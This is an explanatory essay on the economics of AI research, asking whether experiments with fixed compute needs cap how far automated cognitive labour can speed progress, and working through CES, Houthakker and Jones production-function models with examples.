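# Do fixed compute needs per experiment make AI research rigid as a whole?

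## What does it mean for AI research to be rigid or flexible in its use of compute?

AI research is mostly experimental. A researcher thinks of a new way to build or train a model, writes the code, trains one model with the change and one without it, and compares them. This takes both *cognitive labour* (L), which is the work of deciding what to try, programming it, and making sense of the results, and *research compute* (K), which is the computing power used to run the experiments. A company that wants faster progress can buy more of either, but it matters whether more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it can, a company with a huge number of AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips could keep speeding up; otherwise, its chips would limit how fast it progresses.

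Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the leading AI companies by these two inputs, much as economists describe a factory by its labour and capital. Labour no longer means only people. The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes AI agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

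Those agents also run on chips, so "compute" can mean several things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between training compute, which produces the finished model, inference compute, which runs finished models (including AI researchers), and experimental compute. Here, research compute means only experimental compute, and the chips that run an AI researcher count as a cost of labour, like a salary. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead uses "compute" to mean the chips that run automated researchers. Its model leaves out experiments, though the paper warns that they could hold back progress.

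Experiments use most of the compute that goes into R&D. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments and other training that never reached a public product, and only 10% to final training runs. They also quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months, so the balance may be changing.

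### Recipes and production functions

A *production function* gives the output obtainable from any given amounts of inputs. In AI research, the output is the pace of progress, for instance how fast algorithms improve.

The most rigid production function is a recipe. Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, gives the example of an instruction to combine each unit of labour with a set amount of capital in order to get a set amount of output. A *technique*, in what follows, is a research method of this kind: so much compute and so much labour for each unit of progress. Economists call the resulting function *Leontief*, or fixed proportions, and write it

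Y = min(bK, aL)

where Y is output, b is the technique's progress per unit of compute and a its progress per unit of labour. Suppose a unit of progress takes 10 units of compute and 1 of labour, so that b is 0.1 and a is 1. With 100 compute and 10 labour, a lab gets 10 units of progress. Ten times the labour still gives 10, because the compute has run out.

At the flexible end stands the *Cobb-Douglas* function, in which output is a product of powers of the inputs:

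Y = K^s × L^(1−s)

Here s is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. If s is 0.5, 100 compute and 100 labour produce 100 units of output, while 100 compute and 400 labour produce 200. With compute fixed, more labour always raises output, but by less and less, since each quadrupling of labour only doubles output.

Between and beyond these lies a whole family, the *CES* functions (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

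Y = (s × K^ρ + (1−s) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. The function approaches the Leontief form as ρ falls towards minus infinity, and the Cobb-Douglas form as ρ approaches 0.

Economists usually report the same property as the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which equals 1/(1−ρ). It is the percentage change in the ratio of inputs that a cost-minimising firm uses when their relative price changes by 1%. If compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to labour, a Leontief lab (σ = 0) keeps the same ratio of compute to labour, because it can only use them in fixed proportions. A lab with σ = 0.7 cuts the ratio by 0.7%. A lab with σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, cuts it by 1%, which keeps each input's share of spending constant. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1.

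The elasticity of substitution, σ, differs from a plain elasticity, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. In the Cobb-Douglas function, the plain elasticities are the exponents, s and 1−s, which can take any value between 0 and 1 while σ is always 1.

### The compute bottleneck objection

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents a sceptic's case for rigidity before arguing against it. The sceptic argues that machine learning is an empirical field, so researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and experiments take compute. Clever researchers will waste less of it, but once they have removed all the waste, adding more of them makes no difference. Research could not stay at the high speed it had reached by then,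 either, because ideas get harder to find. Each advance takes more experiments than the last, so progress slows down on a fixed stock of chips.

People who hold this view describe it in similar terms. Epoch AI warned in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* that a model in which cognitive labour alone drives progress will overstate the case for runaway improvement if experiments also matter. It went further in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* and argued that progress needs both cognitive effort and experimental data, which are complementary to some degree. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, expects that experimental compute and data would become the binding constraints if cognitive effort grew by many orders of magnitude while little else changed.

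There is little direct evidence for this view. Epoch AI pointed out that, among software fields, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each roughly three- to fourfold a year. That suggests experiments matter but, as Epoch AI conceded, it can't show how far labour could replace them. The argument therefore relies on an analogy with manufacturing. One well-known estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7, and Epoch AI argued that a similar figure in AI research would stop a software-driven acceleration before it had improved efficiency even tenfold.

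Why should 0.7 be so much worse than 1? The CES formula gives the answer in a few lines. Measure both inputs in units of what a lab has today, so that K = 1, L = 1 and the present pace of research is also 1. Now hold compute at 1 and let labour grow:

Y = (s + (1−s) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, L^ρ is 1 divided by a positive power of L, so it shrinks towards zero as L grows. The labour term disappears and only s remains in the brackets. Output therefore tends to

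s^(1/ρ)

and never passes it. This is the *ceiling*: the level that output cannot pass when labour grows without limit and compute is fixed. (With K units of compute the ceiling is K times as high, so doubling the chips doubles it.) An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43, which Forethought rounds to −0.4. With s at 0.5 the ceiling is then 2^2.5, or about 6. No number of researchers, however brilliant, could make AI research go more than about six times as fast as it does now. At ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 2^5, or 32. At ρ = 0 there is none, because the function has become Cobb-Douglas and output grows as L^(1−s) for as long as labour does.

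The pace of research with compute held at 1 and s at 0.5 works out as follows:

| Labour | Leontief | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| No limit | 1 | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

The last three columns are nearly equal at first. Doubling labour raises output by 38% when ρ is −0.4 and by 41% when it is 0, a difference that would be very hard to detect in real data. After a millionfold increase in labour, the two outputs differ by a factor of nearly 180. This is a serious problem for applying estimates from manufacturing to AI research. Forethought notes that such estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, while the objection depends on them holding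 over many orders of magnitude. Forethought also reports that published estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling anywhere from about 2 to about 100.

Another weak point in the calculation is the weight s, which Forethought sets at 0.5 for convenience. At today's inputs, 1% more compute raises the pace of research by s percent. If compute is already the scarcer input, s is high and the ceiling is low. With ρ at −0.4, an s of 0.7 gives a ceiling of 2.4 and an s of 0.3 gives one of 20, so the choice of s matters about as much as the choice of ρ. Spending offers a rough guide to s, since a firm that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up the other two thirds, and the same split held for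 research, which is a loose assumption, s would be about two thirds and the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 would be a little under 3.

The objection could still be right. A CES function with a negative ρ has a ceiling, and if it describes AI research, extra researchers will eventually stop helping. But the function represents research as a single process with a fixed degree of flexibility. One of Forethought's replies is that there are several routes to better AI, and a lab can take whichever makes the best use of its inputs.

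### Three rigid methods

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and knows three methods, all of them Leontief. For one unit of progress, method A takes 10 units of compute and 1 of labour, perhaps because researchers try many variations at full size and keep the best. Method B takes 3 of each. Method C takes 1 unit of compute and 10 of labour, perhaps because researchers spend weeks on theory and small trials before running anything large.

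| | 10 labour | 100 labour | 1,000 labour | 10,000 labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A alone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Method B alone | 3.3 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Method C alone | 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Best choice | 10 | 33 | 100 | 100 |

Each method has a maximum output that adding people cannot raise, which is 10 units for method A and 33 for B. Yet the lab as a whole goes from 10 to 33 to 100 units as its labour grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000, because it changes method along the way. The bottom row is an *aggregate production function*, which gives the most output obtainable from given inputs when any available technique can be used. Unlike the rows above it, it is very close to a Cobb-Douglas function with equal exponents, Y = √(KL/10), which would give 10, 32 and 100 for the first three columns.

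The lab can also combine methods, which lets it fully use ratios of compute to labour that fall between those each method needs. With 50 units of labour, A alone yields 10 units of progress and B alone about 17, but the lab can get 20.4 by making 5.6 units with A and 14.8 with B, which uses all its compute and labour.

Changes in prices lead to the same behaviour. Method A is cheapest when a unit of labour costs more than 3.5 times as much as a unit of compute. C is cheapest when labour costs less than about 0.29 times as much, and B is cheapest in between. As labour got cheaper, a lab that minimised its costs would therefore go from using 10 units of compute per unit of labour to using 0.1. An economist who saw only the lab's total labour and compute would conclude that it substituted labour for compute quite easily.

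Jones concludes that production functions in general summarize the techniques people have found. A firm that wants to use its inputs in a very different ratio usually can't adapt its old technique and needs a new one suited to that ratio. The firm's overall flexibility therefore depends on whether anyone has discovered such a technique.

The flexibility in the example has a limit, though. With 10,000 units of labour, the Cobb-Douglas formula would give 316 units of progress, but the lab still gets 100, because even method C takes 1 unit of compute per unit of progress and the lab has only 100 units of compute. With any finite list of techniques, the ceiling on progress is the stock of compute divided by the least compute that any technique on the list needs per unit of progress. To raise the ceiling without more compute, the lab would have to find a new method. If method D took, say, 0.1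 units of compute and 100 units of labour per unit of progress, the ceiling would be 1,000, and the lab would need 100,000 units of labour to reach it.

We can then restate the compute bottleneck objection as a claim about which techniques exist. In its strongest form, the objection is that no technique like D exists, because every route to real progress includes some *frontier-scale experiments*, meaning experiments that use a sizeable fraction of the compute of the largest current training run. Showing that each experiment needs a fixed amount of compute isn't enough to establish this, because all three methods in the example have fixed needs.

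The example's numbers also favour flexibility, because each time the compute need falls, the labour need rises in about the same proportion. If method C instead took 100 units of labour per unit of progress, going from 100 to 1,000 units of labour would raise the lab's output only from 33 to 39, and the lab would look nearly as rigid as its methods. The lab's flexibility therefore depends on how the input needs of the available techniques are spread out.

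### Heights, incomes and the Pareto distribution

One kind of spread matters more than any other here. In a *Pareto distribution* the chance of drawing a value greater than x falls as a power of x:

chance of exceeding x = (m/x)^α

where m is the smallest possible value and α is the *tail exponent*. With α at 1, half of all draws exceed twice the minimum, one in ten exceeds ten times the minimum, and one in a thousand exceeds a thousand times. With α at 2 the same chances are a quarter, one in a hundred and one in a million. A lower exponent means a heavier tail, that is, more very large values.

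Jones explains what is special about this with a thought experiment. Suppose we pick Americans at random, one after another, and keep track of the greatest height and the highest income so far. When someone breaks the height record, the chance that they beat it by more than 5% gets smaller as the record rises, and eventually reaches zero, since nobody is ten feet tall. For income, that chance is about the same whether the record is $240,000 a year or several million. Jones cites a study that found this for American incomes between $100,000 and $30 million in the early 1990s.

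If a draw beats the record x, the chance that it is at least g times x is (m/gx)^α divided by (m/x)^α, which simplifies to (1/g)^α and so depends on the exponent α but not on x. When α is 2, a new record has a 91% chance of exceeding the old one by more than 5% and a 25% chance of at least doubling it, whether it is the first record or the thousandth. The median new record beats the old one by about 41% when α is 2 and by 100% when α is 1.

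For research, the relevant quantity drawn for each technique is its progress per unit of compute, b, which is 0.1 for method A, a third for B, 1 for C and 10 for the hypothetical D. If b is distributed like height, the search for techniques that need less compute for the same progress soon yields only tiny improvements, and the ceiling barely moves. If b is distributed like income, new records become rarer, but each is as likely as the last to double the ceiling. Whether a lab could use those techniques also depends on how much labour they take, and so on the spread of a as well as b. Economists have proved general versions of the three-method example, showing that rigid techniques with Pareto-distributed needs together produce a Cobb-Douglas function.

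## How did Houthakker get a smooth production function from rigid firms?

Hendrik Houthakker, a Dutch-American economist who taught at Harvard from 1960 to 1994 (Taylor 2024, *Hendrik S. Houthakker (1924–2008)*), published the earliest of these proofs in a five-page paper in 1955. The paper belongs to *activity analysis*, which treats production as a choice among fixed recipes. The lab with three methods was a small example. In *Some Recent Developments in the Theory of Production*, Solow (1967) called this approach the one major advance in the pure theory of production in twenty years, and thought it had mostly confirmed and deepened the older theory, in which inputs replace one another smoothly. Houthakker found a case where the two theories give exactly the same answer.

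In the three-method example, the lab could use any method as much as it liked, so long as it had the inputs. But Houthakker's production units each have limited capacity, so to produce more, an industry has to bring in other units, which need more inputs for the same output.

### One input

Suppose labour is the only input, and an industry consists of many workshops, each able to make at most one unit of output. The first needs 1 worker to make its unit, the second 2, the third 3, and so on. With 55 workers the industry can make at most 10 units, by staffing the ten workshops that need the fewest. To make 20 units it needs 210 workers. Every workshop is completely rigid, because workers beyond the number it needs add nothing. But the industry's output keeps rising as its workforce grows, and is roughly the square root of twice the number of workers.

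Nobody has to plan which workshops run. If a unit of output sells for 1 and a worker costs 0.1, the first ten workshops can pay their workers and the eleventh can't. If the wage falls to 0.05, workshops eleven to twenty open as well. A workshop runs if its *quasi-rent*, the revenue left after paying for its inputs, is zero or more.

### Two inputs, evenly spread

Houthakker's own calculation has two inputs, which we can take to be compute and labour. Each unit needs k of compute and l of labour per unit of output. (In the notation of the previous section, k is 1/b and l is 1/a.) Let r be the price of compute and w the price of labour, both measured in output. A unit then runs, at full capacity, if

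rk + wl ≤ 1

and otherwise stays idle. On a chart with k along the bottom and l up the side, the units that run fill a triangle. One corner is at zero, one is at 1/r on the compute axis, and one is at 1/w on the labour axis.

Everything now depends on how much capacity lies at each point of the chart. In the simplest case the capacity is spread evenly, with one unit of output for each unit of area. Total output is then the area of the triangle:

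Y = 1/(2rw)

The average point of a triangle like this lies a third of the way along each axis, so the average compute used per unit of output is 1/(3r) and the average labour is 1/(3w). Multiplying by output gives the totals:

K = Y/(3r) and L = Y/(3w)

Multiplying these two together gives KL = Y²/(9rw). The first equation gives 1/(rw) = 2Y, so the prices drop out and KL = 2Y³/9. Rearranged, this is

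Y = (4.5 × K × L)^(1/3)

This is a Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of one third on each input. No unit in the industry can replace compute with labour, but the industry as a whole has an elasticity of substitution of 1.

Here is what happens if the industry has 36 units of compute and its labour grows:

| | 36 labour | 288 labour | 2,304 labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 18 | 36 | 72 |
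| Average compute per unit of output | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average labour per unit of output | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Highest compute need accepted | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Highest labour need accepted | 6 | 24 | 96 |
| Price of compute relative to labour | 1 | 8 | 64 |

Each time labour grows eightfold, output doubles. Compute is fixed, so average compute per unit of output halves, while average labour quadruples. The cut-offs move in the same proportions, so the most labour-intensive unit that runs uses four times as much labour per unit of output as before.

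Output has no ceiling, but it grows slowly with labour. Ten times the labour raises output by a factor of only 2.2, and a thousand times the labour raises it by a factor of 10. These gains are no larger than those from the CES function with ρ at −0.2 in the previous section. A millionfold increase in labour raises output by a factor of 100, well past that function's ceiling.

### The general case

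Houthakker allowed capacity to be spread unevenly, with a density of

A × k^(m−1) × l^(n−1)

where A sets how much capacity there is overall. (Here m is an exponent, not the minimum value in the earlier Pareto formula.) The even spread is the case where A, m and n are all 1. A higher m makes units that need little compute rarer compared with units that need a lot, and n does the same for labour.

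The derivation follows the same steps, with integrals in place of areas. Output is the density added up over all the units that run:

Y = ∬ A × k^(m−1) × l^(n−1) dk dl, over all k and l with rk + wl ≤ 1

Now measure each unit's needs by what they cost, u = rk and v = wl. The condition for running becomes u + v ≤ 1, which is the same triangle whatever the prices are, and the prices come out in front of the integral:

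Y = A × c / (r^m × w^n)

where c depends only on m and n. Total compute is the same integral with an extra k inside it, and total labour has an extra l. Working these out gives

rK = Y × m/(m+n+1) and wL = Y × n/(m+n+1)

The industry therefore always spends the same share of its output on compute, and the same share on labour, at any prices. Solving these for r and w and putting them back into the equation for output gives

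Y = constant × A^(1/(m+n+1)) × K^(m/(m+n+1)) × L^(n/(m+n+1))

Agaltsov, Molchanov and Shananin (2017) state the same result in *Inverse problems in models of resource distribution*. Setting A, m and n to 1 in their formula gives the 4.5 found above.

The exponents can greatly affect how much extra labour raises output. If m is 2 and n is 1, so that low compute needs are rare, labour has an exponent of a quarter, and multiplying labour by eight raises output by 68%. If m is 1 and n is 2, labour has an exponent of a half, and the same increase nearly triples output.

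### Where the Pareto distribution comes in

The Pareto distribution in the title of Houthakker's paper describes productivity, which is output per unit of input and therefore the inverse of the input needs described so far. With the even spread, among units that need between 0 and 1 of compute, one in ten needs less than 0.1 and so has an output of more than 10 per unit of compute. One in a thousand needs less than 0.001 and has an output of more than 1,000. This is a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1. In general, the capacity with compute needs below x is proportional to x^m, so the capacity with productivity above B is proportional to 1/B^m. The tail exponent is therefore m for compute and, by the same reasoning, n for labour.

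An even spread is a strong assumption near zero. To get 100 times as much output from the same compute, the industry in the table would need a million times as much labour, and also enough units that use, on average, a hundredth of the compute. Agaltsov and colleagues point out that Houthakker's distribution always includes such units, however close to zero their compute needs are. They call this a "horn of plenty" and take it as a reason to be critical of the popular Cobb-Douglas function. If every unit needed some minimum amount of compute, the ceiling on output would return.

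### Why returns to scale decrease

The exponents on compute and labour add up to (m+n)/(m+n+1), which is always less than 1. In the even case they add up to two thirds, so doubling both inputs raises output by only 59%, whereas it would have doubled the three-method lab's progress.

This happens because the cheapest units have limited capacity. The industry uses them first, and once they are full it can grow only by turning to more expensive ones. Førsund and Vislie (2011), in *From Macro Growth to Disaggregated Production Studies*, describe measuring the effect by dividing the average unit's needs by the needs of a unit that uses the inputs in the same ratio and only just breaks even. With 36 of each input, the average unit in the table needs 2 of compute and 2 of labour, and the break-even unit needs 3 of each. The ratio is two thirds, so 1% more of both inputs gives about 0.67% more output.

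In the even case, compute and labour each receive a third of output, and the remaining third is quasi-rent, which goes to the owners of the low-cost units. Solow notes that the scarce factor behind this income could be equipment, a manager's ability or a good location, and that nobody ever has to add these up into a single quantity. In the general formula, the scarce factor appears only through A, which has an exponent of 1/(m+n+1). If A, compute and labour all double, output doubles, so the decreasing returns come from adding compute and labour to a fixed stock of opportunities.

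### Research projects in place of firms

The algebra also works if each unit is a research project that needs fixed amounts of compute and labour and yields its result once. A project that takes 20 units of compute and 5 of labour and produces 10 units of progress has a k of 2, an l of 0.5 and a capacity of 10. A lab with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed amount of cognitive labour wants the set of projects that adds up to the most progress.

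The lab doesn't need a market to find the best allocation of its compute and labour. Agaltsov and colleagues recall a general theorem that the best use of fixed resources always corresponds to some set of prices at which every profitable technique is fully used and every unprofitable one is unused. For a lab, these prices measure scarcity, so the price of compute is the extra progress that one more unit would make possible. The lab should fund a project if the progress it yields is at least equal to the value, at these prices, of the compute and labour it uses.

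The first two columns of the table illustrate this if we read output as progress. With 36 units of labour, the lab funds a project that needs 5 units of compute and 0.5 units of labour per unit of progress, perhaps a brute-force search over training settings. It turns down one that needs 1 unit of compute and 12 units of labour, perhaps a long theoretical analysis with a few small tests. When labour grows to 288 units, compute becomes twice as valuable and labour a quarter as valuable, so the lab reverses both decisions. Across the whole portfolio, it drops projects that used 19.8 units of compute and yielded 5.1 units of progress, and uses that compute for new projects that yield 23.1.

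The three-method lab stopped gaining from extra labour once it used only method C. This lab never stops gaining, which gives a stronger answer to the compute bottleneck objection, but only if there are always more projects that need very little compute, and even then the speed-up is slow.

The assumption of limited capacity fits research better than manufacturing. Jones objects to it as a model of ideas because a firm with a good idea can use that idea for every unit it makes and has no reason to use worse ones. But once a lab has tested whether a change to a model helps, repeating the test teaches it little. The lab has to move on to another question, and it may run out of informative questions that take little compute to answer. Jones's objection is stronger for general methods. For instance, a reliable way to predict the results of large training runs from small ones could help with thousands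 of questions, and choosing the best such method is closer to Jones's model than to Houthakker's.

Houthakker's model also adds up output across units, which works for tonnes of cement but not for research. Two projects that fix the same flaw in a training method are worth little more than either one alone. And if a theoretical idea yields nothing until someone tries it in a large training run, the idea and the run are one project, and its k has to include the compute for the run. A lab that listed them separately would overestimate how many low-compute projects it had.

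An even bigger problem may be that the lab has to know each project's needs and yield in advance, because all of the model's flexibility comes from choosing which projects to fund. If a lab couldn't tell its projects apart and funded them at random, the average compute and labour needed per unit of progress would stay the same however many it funded. The lab as a whole would then be a Leontief producer, as rigid as its projects.

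Real labs are somewhere in between. They usually have a fair idea of how much compute an experiment will use, but a much worse idea of what they will learn from it. The result can still hold, because a lab could rank projects by the progress it expects from each and be right on average over many of them. But then the relevant distribution is that of *expected* needs, which could be much narrower than the one observed afterwards. A researcher may later find that a few tiny experiments led to enormous gains and conclude that the tail is heavy. But if nobody could have picked out those experiments beforehand, a lab with more labour couldn't have shifted towards them.

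### Johansen, Sato and the distribution of capacity

In 1967 Solow called Houthakker's paper neglected and hoped someone would push it further. Leif Johansen and Sato did so in the 1970s. *The distribution approach to the aggregation of production functions* (1987) credits Houthakker with starting the approach, Johansen with elaborating it and Sato with extending it.

In a 1959 paper, Johansen proposed that a firm can choose among many ratios of capital to labour when planning a plant, but can't change the ratio once the plant is built. Economists call this *putty-clay*, since the plant is soft at first and then hardens. Førsund and Vislie trace how this idea led to Johansen's 1972 book, which treats an industry as a collection of plants with fixed ratios and calculates the most they can produce together from given inputs. The method works with any distribution of capacity, including a plain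 list of plants. Førsund and Vislie illustrate it with the Swedish cement industry of 1974, where the inputs were labour and energy, and others have applied it to a crisis in the Norwegian tanker fleet in the 1960s.

Research projects are a bit like putty-clay plants. A team planning a project can often choose between a large sweep of experiments and a smaller number of carefully designed ones, but it has less choice once the code is written and the runs are scheduled. The projects on a lab's list therefore reflect what was scarce when people thought of them. If cognitive labour suddenly became abundant, the old list would contain too few projects that use a lot of it, and the lab would look more rigid at first than after its researchers had drawn up a new list.

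Brown (1980), in *The Measurement of Capital Aggregates*, explains that Sato generalised the result in another way in 1975, by letting individual firms substitute to some extent between inputs and letting capacity follow distributions other than Pareto. Houthakker's result then becomes a special case, as does a 1968 result by Levhari, who found a distribution that turns Leontief firms into a CES industry. The same method can therefore produce an aggregate with or without a ceiling.

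Economists still use the approach. *Simple efficiency‑distribution models of production, with an application to robotics* (2022) uses it to study how vulnerable human wages are to robots. The approach is attractive partly because it needs only the observed distribution of productivity and the share of output paid to the inputs that can vary, not a measure of the capital stock. Posada (2025), in *Differences and Connections Between Individual (Leontief Type) Activities and Aggregate (Cobb-Douglas Type)*, also pairs Leontief establishments with a Cobb-Douglas economy, but assumes that the economy has constant returns to scale, which Houthakker's derivation does not give.

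Brown thought that Houthakker's approach replaced the assumption of a smooth production function with the assumption of a stable distribution of capacity, which is at least as hard to estimate. Brown asked whether the firms that enter an industry resemble the ones that leave. This question is important for research because a project is used up once it yields its result. Houthakker's function describes what a lab can get from the projects on its list this year. It will also describe next year only if researchers keep thinking of new projects with the same spread of needs, including some that take hardly any compute.

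## How did Jones get the same shape from the search for better techniques?

A lab that works out how to learn as much from smaller experiments can use the same method on later questions. Charles Jones, then an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model in which a producer can reuse techniques without limit, and found that it also leads to a Cobb-Douglas function.

Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, pictured the search for techniques as drawing balls out of a hat. Each ball has two numbers on it, a technique's a (for labour) and its b (for compute). Jones was writing about whole economies, so in that paper b refers to capital in general. The version published in 2005 kept this idea but used a much simpler proof, which came out of comments by the economist Samuel Kortum.

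Whitfill and Wu give an example of what raises b in AI research. If a lab can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth the size of its largest training run, it can run a thousand times as many of them on the same chips. They treat this advantage as fixed. In Jones's model, a lab could choose it by picking among the methods it has found, and might accept a method that takes far more of its researchers' time if it gives a higher b.

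The model separates the effort of finding methods from the effort of using them. N is the number of attempts anyone has made so far to find a method, while K and L are the compute and labour the lab uses to apply its chosen method.

### Choosing from a menu

Jones starts with a simple version that leaves out chance. Past search has given the lab a menu of techniques, and for any a on the menu the highest available b is

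b = N × a^(−η)

More search raises N, which improves the whole menu. The parameter η sets the tradeoff between a and b, so a lab that gives up 1% of a gets about η percent more b. The three rigid methods in the earlier example and the hypothetical method D all lie on or very near a menu with N = 0.1 and η = 1.

Each technique yields the smaller of bK and aL. If bK is larger, some compute sits idle, and the lab would do better with a technique that has slightly less b and slightly more a. If aL is larger, some labour sits idle, and the lab should move the other way. It therefore picks the technique for which bK = aL. Substituting the menu for b gives N × a^(−η) × K = a × L, and so

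a = (N × K/L)^(1/(1+η))

Progress is a × L, which works out as

Y = (N × K)^(1/(1+η)) × L^(η/(1+η))

This is a Cobb-Douglas function whose exponents add up to 1. For the menu with N = 0.1 and η = 1, it becomes √(KL/10), which the three methods nearly matched.

Suppose a menu has N at 1 and η at 2, and a lab has 1 unit of compute and 1 of labour. Its best technique has a and b both at 1, and it makes 1 unit of progress. If its labour grows to 1,000 units, the lab switches to a technique with a at 0.1 and b at 100. Its 1,000 units of labour can then support 100 units of progress, and so can its 1 unit of compute. With the old technique, it would still make 1 unit of progress and leave 999 units of labour unused.

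This argument depends on η being the same everywhere on the menu. If compute-saving methods required giving up more and more of a for each further gain in b, the lab would become less flexible as its labour grew. Jones therefore asked what kind of search would produce a menu with a constant η.

### Drawing techniques at random

Suppose each new technique's a and b are independent draws from two Pareto distributions, with tail exponents α for labour and β for compute. We can choose units of labour and compute so that the smallest possible a and b are both 1, which affects only a constant in the final formula. The probability that a technique's a exceeds x is then 1/x^α, and the probability that its b exceeds x is 1/x^β.

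Suppose a lab has 10 units each of compute and labour. A technique yields more than 100 units of progress if its a and b are both above 10. When both exponents are 1, each has a one-in-ten chance of being above 10, so one technique in a hundred yields that much.

If the lab has 40 units of labour and the same compute, a technique that yields more than 200 units needs a b above 20, which has a chance of one in twenty, and an a above 5, which has a chance of one in five. The chance of both is again one in a hundred. With four times the labour, the lab gets twice the progress from a technique that is just as hard to find, because it can accept a lower a and look for a higher b.

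In general, a technique yields more than y if b is above y/K and a is above y/L. Multiplying the two chances gives

p = K^β × L^α / y^(α+β)

(This holds when y is larger than both K and L. For a smaller y, every technique meets at least one of the two conditions.) The lab's inputs appear only in the product K^β × L^α, which already has the Cobb-Douglas form. The rest of the proof moves from a single technique to the best of many.

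If the lab has found n techniques, the chance that none of them yields more than y is (1−p)^n. Jones lets n itself be random. Each attempt at research produces one technique on average, but may produce none or several, so that N attempts lead to about N techniques. More exactly, n follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent chance events. Averaging (1−p)^n over all the possible values of n gives

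chance that the best technique yields at most y = e^(−Np) = exp(−N × K^β × L^α / y^(α+β))

Statisticians call this a *Fréchet distribution*, and it commonly describes the largest of many draws from a heavy-tailed distribution. In the example with 10 units of each input, 100 attempts produce on average one technique that yields more than 100 units, and the chance of finding none that good is e^(−1), or about 37%.

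The average of the Fréchet distribution gives Jones's main result:

expected Y = c × (N × K^β × L^α)^(1/(α+β))

Here c is a number that depends only on α+β. The exponent on compute is β/(α+β) and the exponent on labour is α/(α+β), so they add up to 1. In the example, c is about 1.77. With 100 attempts, the lab's expected progress is 177 units with 10 units of labour and 354 units with 40.

Jones requires α+β to be greater than 1, because otherwise the tail is so heavy that rare, enormous successes make the average infinite. This doesn't affect substitution, since the median of the best technique's yield is (N × K^β × L^α / ln 2)^(1/(α+β)), which is finite and Cobb-Douglas for any positive exponents. The Poisson assumption isn't essential either, because in an appendix Jones fixes the number of techniques and, as that number grows large, gets the same function.

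It may seem odd that a trade-off between a and b emerges at all, when the draws are independent and a technique that saves compute is no more likely than any other to need a lot of labour. The trade-off exists only among the best techniques. A technique with an outstanding a and an outstanding b is much rarer than one with only an outstanding b, so a lab that insists on a very high b usually has to settle for a modest a. If we join up all the pairs of a and b that a new technique has the same chance of beating, they form the curve

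b = constant × a^(−α/β)

This is the same menu as before, with η = α/β. Because the distribution is Pareto, η is constant along the whole menu.

### What the exponents mean

Jones's main numerical example uses an α of 5 and a β of 2.5, which makes the exponent one third on compute and two thirds on labour. If labour grows a thousandfold and compute stays fixed, expected progress grows 100-fold (1,000^(2/3)), provided the lab has found enough techniques to include one suited to the new ratio of labour to compute. A lab with a single Leontief technique that already used all its compute would gain nothing from the extra labour.

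Changing β while keeping α at 5 has a large effect:

| Tail exponent for compute (β) | Exponent on compute | Exponent on labour | Progress after a thousandfold rise in labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 10 times |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 32 times |
| 2.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 100 times |
| 1 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 316 times |

A lower β means more techniques that get an exceptional amount of progress out of each unit of compute. Compute then has a smaller exponent, which may seem surprising. Compute is scarce in these examples, and a lab can get around the scarcity by switching to techniques that need less of it. If these are easy to find, the lab gives up little a for each gain in b, and its stock of chips limits it less. Extra labour is worth much less when such techniques are hard to find.

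When the lab in Jones's example gets a thousand times the labour, it switches to a technique with about a hundred times the b and about a tenth of the a. Jones's second result is that when an economy's capital keeps growing along with its output, technical change is *labour-augmenting* in the long run, meaning that a rises in the techniques people use while b shows no trend. A lab with fixed compute and growing labour moves the other way, towards techniques with an ever higher b.

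In principle, a lab's budget also gives the exponents, because each exponent equals its input's share of spending. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) used this reasoning in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* to model AI progress since the 1970s as a Cobb-Douglas function of computing power and the number of researchers. They cited Houthakker and Jones as one possible justification for that form. They put the exponent on compute at about 0.2, because pay accounts for about 80% of the value added by American research and development organisations. In Jones's model, α would then be four times β, and a thousandfold rise in labour would multiply progress by about 250.

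That figure is probably too optimistic for a modern AI company, because it comes from the scientific research industry as a whole, most of which buys far fewer chips per researcher. If compute instead makes up two thirds of research costs, as the rough calculation from model training costs suggested, β is twice α and the same rise in labour multiplies progress by only 10. Both calculations assume the Cobb-Douglas form, so neither is evidence for it.

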